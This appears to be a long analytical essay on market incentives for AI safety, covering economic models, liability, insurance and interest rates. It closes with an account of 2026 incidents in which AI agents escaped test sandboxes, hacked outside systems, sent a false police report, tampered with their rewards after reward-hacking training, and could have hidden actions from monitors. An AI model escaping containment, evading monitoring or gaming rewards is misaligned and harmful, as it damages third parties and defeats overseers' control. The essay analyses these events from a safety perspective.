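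Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, turned this reasoning into a model. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee, and the firms add safety training of their own and compete for customers. The model lowers a firm's production costs, but accidents such as bad legal advice cost the firm fines or reputation. Its cost per unit of output is

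cost = *a* + *b* ÷ (safety data)^*β*,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how much accidents cost the firm, and *β* how quickly more training reduces them. A firm benefits from its own safety data and, less efficiently, from the provider's. If it pays for any of its own, it continues until

safety data = (*β* × *b* × *A* ÷ *λ*)^(1 ÷ (1 + *β*)),

where *λ* is the price of a training example and *A* is how much the firm's profit depends on its costs.

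Competition mostly helps safety in this model. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1) and *β* = 1, each firm wants about 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximise their combined profit. But adding competitors also shrinks each firm's profit, and so its reason to invest. In a market with few firms, another competitor can therefore lower overall safety.

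The provider has a weaker incentive because its safety training helps every customer, but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. The firms may all be willing to pay for more training, but they don't because each bargains separately. A legal minimum standard can make up the shortfall, and in Tsoy's model it never reduces the total level of safety. By contrast, in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), with one provider and one firm, weak rules could reduce safety. A very strict standard can still lead firms to stop using the AI model, or the provider to leave the market.

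These results assume that regulators enforce the rules perfectly and that AI does not let one firm drive out the others. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and models only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. That limit seems to matter because, in the formula, if nobody notices a fault, accidents cost the firm nothing, so *b* is zero and the firm buys no safety data.

### A loss larger than the company

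A developer can underinvest even when it knows the danger exactly. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a company's AI system may cause a catastrophe, and that spending *s* billion dollars on safety reduces the risk to

risk = 1% × e^(−*s*).

The company is worth $500 billion and cannot lose more than that. It chooses *s* to minimise its spending plus its own expected loss, in billions of dollars:

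*s* + 500 × 1% × e^(−*s*) = *s* + 5 × e^(−*s*).

It stops when another dollar of spending saves it one dollar, which happens when 5 × e^(−*s*) = 1. That gives *s* = ln 5, or about $1.6 billion, and leaves a risk of 0.2%.

If the catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, the same calculation starts from an expected loss of $1,000 billion. The best level of spending is then ln 1,000, or about $6.9 billion, and the remaining risk is 0.001%. The extra $5.3 billion would reduce the world's expected loss by $199 billion but the company's by less than $1 billion.

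Computer security has a similar rule. Gordon and Loeb proved in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to AI agents. The company in the example spends 32% of its own expected loss, so a manager following the rule would see nothing wrong, but whether that is enough depends almost entirely on whose loss is counted.

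If achieving the same reduction in risk takes ten times as much money, the first dollar saves the company only 50 cents, so it spends nothing and the risk stays at 1%. The world would still want about $46 billion spent. A company that wrongly believes its risk is 0.1% also spends nothing, even at the original price.

Delay can cost more than safety research. Suppose a few months of extra testing would lose the company $10 billion of sales to competitors. To pay for itself, the testing would have to cut the risk by 2 percentage points, which is impossible if the whole risk is 1%. For the world, a cut of 0.01 points would be enough to justify the testing. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts with the support of about 30 governments, describes the same pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk. It adds that developers have commercial reasons to keep important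 information secret. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell which companies are careful, so it is hard for a careful company to charge more for its products.

### How much would be worth spending?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates what a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, even if that society gives no weight to future generations. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person, about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and during which Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output.

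How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones uses the same exponential form as the illustration, but allows that some of the risk may be impossible to remove. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of national output every year for a decade. The average across his simulations is over 8%, and the figure in his baseline case is 15.8%.

The highest of these figures looks wrong on the draft's own assumptions. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, safety work can remove half of it, and spending a full year's national output would achieve half of that reduction. That spending, $85,000 a person, would therefore lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 a person. Yet the model's recommended spending over the decade is more than one and a half years' output. The discrepancy appears to come from comparing the value of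 a lifetime with one year of spending instead of ten.

The basic argument still holds despite this problem. Spending 1% of output for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, and it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would lower the risk that much. In the invented example, the first billion dollars removes 63% of the risk, while in Jones's baseline, removing a quarter of it would take a full year of American output.

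*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) examines how much extinction risk a government acting for everyone should accept in exchange for much faster growth. One comparison is between risk-free growth of 1.75% a year and letting AI take over economic decisions, which would either kill everyone at once or raise growth to 30%. With a discount rate of 3%, the government should accept a risk of at most 0.28% (the paper's text misprints this as 0.0028%). The paper also finds that removing even a very low risk would be worth giving up at least 10% of consumption a year.

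These results depend heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. The 0.28% comes from a standard assumption that there is a limit to how much welfare consumption can add. If every doubling of consumption instead adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are, the acceptable risk rises to 45%. Growiec and Prettner prefer the first assumption because most studies of individual behaviour support it, but they admit that nobody knows whether it describes choices about extinction. Still, people who accept it have good reason to want far more safety work than a company would buy for itself, though this gives developers no incentive to do the work until somebody pays for it.

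### Do richer societies become safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell offer a more hopeful argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Growth makes technology more dangerous, but it also makes people more willing to pay for safety. In an early version of the model, as Growiec and Prettner describe it,

yearly risk = constant × consumption^*ε* × safety^(−*β*).

If *ε* is 1 and *β* is 1.5, doubling both consumption and safety work reduces the yearly risk by 29%. If only consumption doubles, the risk doubles.

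As people get richer, they have a reason to increase safety work, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth at least as much as before. Jones assumes that doubling a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much, so the person would pay at least four times as much for the same small reduction in the risk of death. The risk may therefore rise while a society is moderately rich and fall once it is very rich. Faster growth might help by shortening the dangerous period.

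This corrective feedback is real, and rich countries do spend more on clean air and safe roads. But in the model a single planner chooses how much safety everyone gets. Reducing extinction risk is a public good, so a person who pays $1,000 towards it receives about one eight-billionth of the benefit. Growiec and Prettner mention that poor coordination could stop the process. Without a government to collect the money, nobody would buy more safety even if everyone wanted it.

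The feedback also needs people to see the risk and still be able to act. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI system that controls the economy and keeps pursuing growth without allowing for its dangers. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is *ε* times the logarithm of consumption, so that it creeps up as the economy grows at rate *g*. Starting from a minimum level of consumption, humanity's expected survival time is then

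√(*π* ÷ (2 × *ε* × *g*)).

With *ε* = 0.0001, that is about 560 years at 5% annual economic growth and about 230 years at 30%. Growth makes people safer only if someone can still turn part of the extra wealth into safety.

### Sales and lawsuits

Customers judge an AI system by what they see it do, so developers can earn as much from a system that behaves well only while people are checking as from one that behaves well because they aligned it. Incidents such as those of 2026 can expose a fault before it causes its worst harm, but customers who have seen no incident cannot tell which kind of system they have bought.

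In Growiec and Prettner's breakdown of the risk, catastrophe requires that very powerful AI arrives, that it takes control, and that its aims either are wrong from the start or fail to adapt later. If each of these four things has a 50% chance, the total risk is 19%. Suppose customers' complaints lead developers to reduce the chance of initially wrong aims to 10%. The total falls only to 14%, because the chance that the aims fail to adapt later stays at 50%, as ordinary use gives little information about how a system will behave decades after it takes control.

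Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought its product. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, although the EU dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. But a victim has to show what caused the harm, and the company has to be able to pay. The American legal scholar Steven Shavell called inability to pay the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Liability gives a company that would go bankrupt at $500 billion the same incentive to take care whether it might do $500 billion of damage or $100 trillion, and the company would pay nothing if nobody survived.

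In 2024, the American legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose an AI system causes $100 million of damage, and the court finds a one in 1,000 chance that the same failure would have caused a $100 trillion catastrophe. The court would add $100 billion in punitive damages, which a very large company could pay. This is the most promising way to make a company account for a loss that nobody could claim for afterwards. However, a judge would have to estimate that chance from very little evidence, and the method works only if the fault causes a small accident first.

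### Insurance

Insurers have a direct interest in measuring risk. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A developer that can show its system is reliable should pay a lower premium, so the premium is the closest thing in this market to a price on risk.

Other insurers have been withdrawing. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is less than a thousandth of the value of the company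 in the illustration.

Many AI losses would happen together, which helps explain insurers' caution. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it expects to pay $100 million and will rarely be wrong by more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and a single fault would trigger every claim, it pays nothing 99% of the time and $10 billion the rest. The expected payout is still $100 million, but a $10 billion loss could ruin the insurer.

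A careful company can see from an exclusion that it carries the risk itself. But an exclusion doesn't show how large the risk is, and a company that reduces the risk gets no discount. Nor does an exclusion affect the part of a loss that exceeds what the company owns, because the company was never going to pay that part. Insurers also learn from claims, so they have little evidence about a danger that has never materialised. They could price hidden faults only if they or someone they trusted could inspect the systems and find them.

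### Share prices and interest rates

A company's shares would probably fall if people learned that its systems were deceiving their users, so investors have good reason to look for such trouble before it becomes public. But share prices are a poor measure of extinction risk. If everyone dies, shares in an AI company and shares in a brewery both become worthless, so an investor who expects this has no reason to sell one and buy the other. The AI company's share price can therefore stay the same relative to other companies' however dangerous its systems become.

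Interest rates could in principle reveal the danger, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish developed this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Asset Pricing* (2023). In a simple version,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *θ* × growth of consumption,

where *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who expect to be much richer also save less, so fear of extinction and hope of abundance both raise interest rates. If *θ* is 1, an extra 1% yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as an extra percentage point of growth. A 1% risk spread over ten years would raise the rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to pick out from ordinary movements.

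Chow and colleagues argued that low long-term rates meant investors did not expect either outcome soon. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) later found that long-term American bond yields usually fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Investors had either become less worried about extreme outcomes or begun to expect slower growth, but yields alone cannot show which.

Even a clear signal from interest rates would do little to correct misaligned AI. Higher rates make data centres more expensive for careful and careless owners alike, and they make safety research more expensive too. A high copper price rewards people for using less copper, but a rise in interest rates doesn't increase the return on making AI safer.

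### Would a superintelligent system restrain itself?

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers whether an AI system's own interests would restrain it. Thompson assumes a system far more capable than people that gives no weight to human welfare and wants resources, such as zinc for making paperclips. It can buy zinc from people or take it. As long as governments can still punish theft and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the system does better by trading.

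That case depends on someone catching the theft. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply a similar theory of deterrence to training language models, with one model answering questions and another checking the answers. They note that heavier penalties discourage bad answers but can also reduce checking, because an auditor that rarely finds errors has less incentive to check. People can design such incentives but also have to maintain them. The researchers had to keep adjusting both models' rewards, which cut false answers on programming tests by up to 52%.

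Thompson then removes the possibility of punishment. If several superintelligent systems control different areas, people can move their work to a less greedy one, so each system has a reason to take less. If people have nowhere to go, a single ruling system still loses future zinc when it takes so much that people stop producing. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything now, *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so, and *T* the yearly yield of a moderate tax. It prefers the tax if

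*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *δ* is how much it values next year's gains compared with this year's. If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, *δ* has to be at least 0.78. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be that patient.

Thompson also considers a system that has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, so that stealing from them is not worth the effort. A fairly patient system would then pay them in advance to produce more. In his account, the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the system, they cannot leave, and the system cares little about the future.

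The argument is useful against the claim that a powerful system with the wrong aims must immediately destroy everything. Its main weakness is that it assumes human work will stay worth having. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. But people also need land, energy and food, which the system could use for something else. Similarly, American farmers could have kept their horses for the jobs horses did relatively well, but feeding them took a lot of cropland. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

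The same inequality gives a different answer if the system can replace people with machines. Suppose the system takes everything and then uses the land and energy to produce 40 a year for itself, instead of the 10 it could get from impoverished people. *δ* would then have to be at least 1.17, so no amount of patience makes the tax worthwhile. Thompson warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term might backfire, but in this case a patient system is more dangerous because it has more to gain from replacing people.

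Competition between such systems may not last either. Growiec and Prettner expect one of them to dominate eventually, because software can copy itself onto all the available hardware and improve faster than its rivals. A system that expects its developers to replace it within a year might also be much less patient than Thompson assumes, at least until it secured its position.

Even if all his assumptions hold, Thompson describes only a limit on harm after people have lost control, when developers can no longer correct the system's aims. He doesn't give developers a reason to prevent that loss of control. In his tax example, people get nothing in return for what they give up, and he accepts that the same logic could describe a slave owner who feeds and educates slaves to keep them productive.

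## What followed the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. (An AI agent carries out a series of steps on a computer without a person directing each one.) Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then found that its own systems had done similar things. These incidents are an early test of whether visible harm leads developers to correct misaligned AI. Both companies paused some of their training and spent more on security. There is little evidence that they did so because of lost customers or worried investors, and they learned about many of the problems from outsiders.

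### The intrusion and the later disclosures

OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards on several models to measure how well they could hack. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared systems and reached the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

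The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts that Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, and announced the connection the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had already missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of tests. The behaviour had first appeared in May, according to CyberScoop, and OpenAI concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security.

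On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its past tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an outside organisation's test environment had an open internet connection by mistake, although the models had been told there was none. One model, Claude Mythos 5, reasoned correctly that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment was real, but then concluded that the environment was simulated.

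More cases became public in the autumn. In November four nonprofits sued five AI developers, and their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), collects press reports of these cases. According to these reports, agents entered an Australian government health database, sent the Philadelphia police a false report and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The suit names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, but the best-documented incidents involve OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

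### Pauses, repairs and a shelved release

The table gives the two companies' main measures in order. The last column relies mostly on what the companies said about their own reasons.

| 2026 | Measure | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic moves about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Managers' judgement, before anyone had noticed an incident |
| July–August | Anthropic reviews old tests and pauses some testing and training | OpenAI's disclosure, then its own findings |
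| July–August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face intrusion and a new model's hacking ability |
| September | OpenAI pauses again, for 11 days | Another escape |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own tests |
| November | Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | Managers' judgement |

OpenAI's first pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of publication, and OpenAI later said that it restarted on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that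 smaller training runs and tests continued throughout.

OpenAI's new monitoring may cost more in the long run than the pause did. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing it monitors, so monitoring $100 million of computing would cost roughly another $20 million. Its earlier monitoring covered only the work it considered riskiest.

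Despite these repairs, a research model used a configuration error on 20 September to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

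Anthropic paused outside organisations' testing of unreleased models' hacking skills, and stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its transfer of 150 engineers began in April, when its security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, so it was not a response to the incidents, though it is sometimes counted as one. In the same month Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks and found problems in more than 10% of them. The company admits that the spring work overlooked tests by outside organisations, where its July incidents turned up.

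On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that work on the next model would start in January instead of November. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called the six-week delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve its successors.

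Both companies also promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside them. This might help, judging by an earlier trial in which METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that test AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards in 2026. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs when they published in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company can also limit what outsiders examine. OpenAI had asked the same two organisations to study only seven days of July for their report on the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

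### Governments and courts

The federal response was mostly voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The next day an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion, so the intrusion can't have prompted it. New York's law on advanced AI, which takes effect in January 2027, was also settled before July.

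The clearest legal reaction came from California, whose attorney general opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits' suit, filed four days before California's, asks a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. No court has ruled on either set of allegations. Both suits came months after the first pauses, though the companies' lawyers would surely have expected legal action.

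Some of the pressure for rules came from the developers' own staff. According to the newsletter of Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and founders, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. By November both chief executives were asking for rules too. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and called for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. This resembles DuPont's position on CFCs. A company that has already restricted itself gains if its rivals have to do the same, which is a reason to discount its stated motives but not to think the rule is bad.

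### Revenue, valuations and new models

OpenAI should have suffered most if customers were punishing unsafe developers, but there is no sign that its sales collapsed. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, up from the more than $40 billion reported in mid-August. Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. These figures are uncertain. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing its first pause.

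Anthropic's sales grew more slowly after July. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), and a reported $16.8 billion in the third quarter. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the second figure from Bloomberg and puts the quarter's growth at 45%. That implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, growth of almost 150%. Zvi attributes the slowdown to users disliking several of Anthropic's models and being impressed by OpenAI's. If he is right, customers left the company with the smaller incidents for the one with the larger incidents because the second company's product was better.

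Investors were not deterred either. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had joined a statement about the company's risk-taking, published the day before the sale. The prospectus had 93 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The shares rose by more than 10% on the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay, though they were recovering from a fall the week before. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster, but one day's trading can't show that they welcomed it.

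Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring public anger and new regulation for all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Part of the harm from each company's mistakes would therefore fall on its rivals, which helps explain why the incentive to be careful is weak.

### Did the incidents cause the corrections?

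The best evidence that the incidents prompted changes is Anthropic's July review, which the company says OpenAI's disclosure prompted. Several fixes also correspond to particular faults. For example, Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that a sandbox is sealed and that each task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task tend to look for another way to complete it. The company probably would not have chosen those measures in August if nothing had gone wrong.

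The larger decisions are harder to explain. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August, the intrusion and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It might have paused even without the intrusion. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the November delay. That delay came eleven days after the share sale and shortly after Democrats, many of whom want to regulate AI, won control of Congress. In their August accounts, neither company mentioned lost sales, insurers or investors as a reason for pausing, but companies don't always publish such reasons.

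There is also nothing to compare these months with. Economists could study the effect of fuel prices on invention because different firms and countries faced different prices. But all the leading AI developers heard about the July intrusion at the same time, while their models were improving quickly and governments were already paying more attention. The order of events can rule out some causes, as it does for the April transfer and the FTC inquiry, but it can't show how much safety work the companies would have done in a year without incidents.

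### Safety research by AI systems

A rise in safety research would be the closest parallel to the energy patents that followed the 1973 oil shock. In the summer of 2026, AI systems proved able to do some of this research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work as safety researchers. The agents proposed methods and data for further training a model, to improve its results on several safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability.

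The study covered ten alignment failures, including deception. Researchers already know how to measure failures of this kind, as they do with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used and to longer test conversations, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents off with ideas from human researchers did not improve the results.

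This could make safety work much cheaper, and companies do more of it when it is cheap. But the method works only where there is a score to improve, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Anthropic also did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use to make models more capable. Nor did it check every ability that the new training might have damaged. The paper appeared in August, only a few weeks after the intrusion, and the study probably began before then, so it is better evidence of what safety research can now do than of what the incidents caused.

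Another Anthropic experiment was more clearly a reaction to the incidents. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the incidents came partly from reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. They trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed such cheating, then put it through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. It did not misbehave as much before this training. The experiment shows that reward hacking can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the July incidents. Anthropic does not think reward hacking was the only cause.

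### The pause commitment Anthropic dropped

Competition had weakened one safeguard five months before the intrusion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling more dangerous models, had included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic changed the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

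Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* replaces the promise with public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic can argue that a promise to stop alone would have let less careful companies take the lead. It took much the same view in its October prospectus, which on Zvi's reading ruled out slowing down unless the whole industry did. A month later, however, it delayed a model on its own. Dropping the promise therefore did not end voluntary pauses, but it left them to managers, who can decide differently when a rival is closer. Amodei now argues that only a law can make every company comply.

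### Recoverable faults and hidden ones

An optimist can say that the companies corrected themselves at real cost, without being legally required to. Within five months of the intrusion, they had stopped valuable training, withheld a finished model and taken on permanent monitoring expenses. Copper miners similarly improved their methods without waiting for a shortage. The correction also spread between rivals when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find faults its own checks had missed.

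A pessimist can reply that these were the easiest faults to correct, because the victims noticed them and could recover. Other faults lasted much longer. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were not running on some of Anthropic's work with contractors, which included 133 million chats without the filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In its later assessment of the hacking incidents, Anthropic conceded that its checks before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

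The pessimist has the better case about the dangers that matter most. The optimist has good evidence, but it concerns faults that somebody eventually noticed, and the companies needed more than one attempt to fix even those. OpenAI's August repairs missed the configuration error that let a model escape in September, and the company could pause and try again only because neither escape had done irreversible damage.
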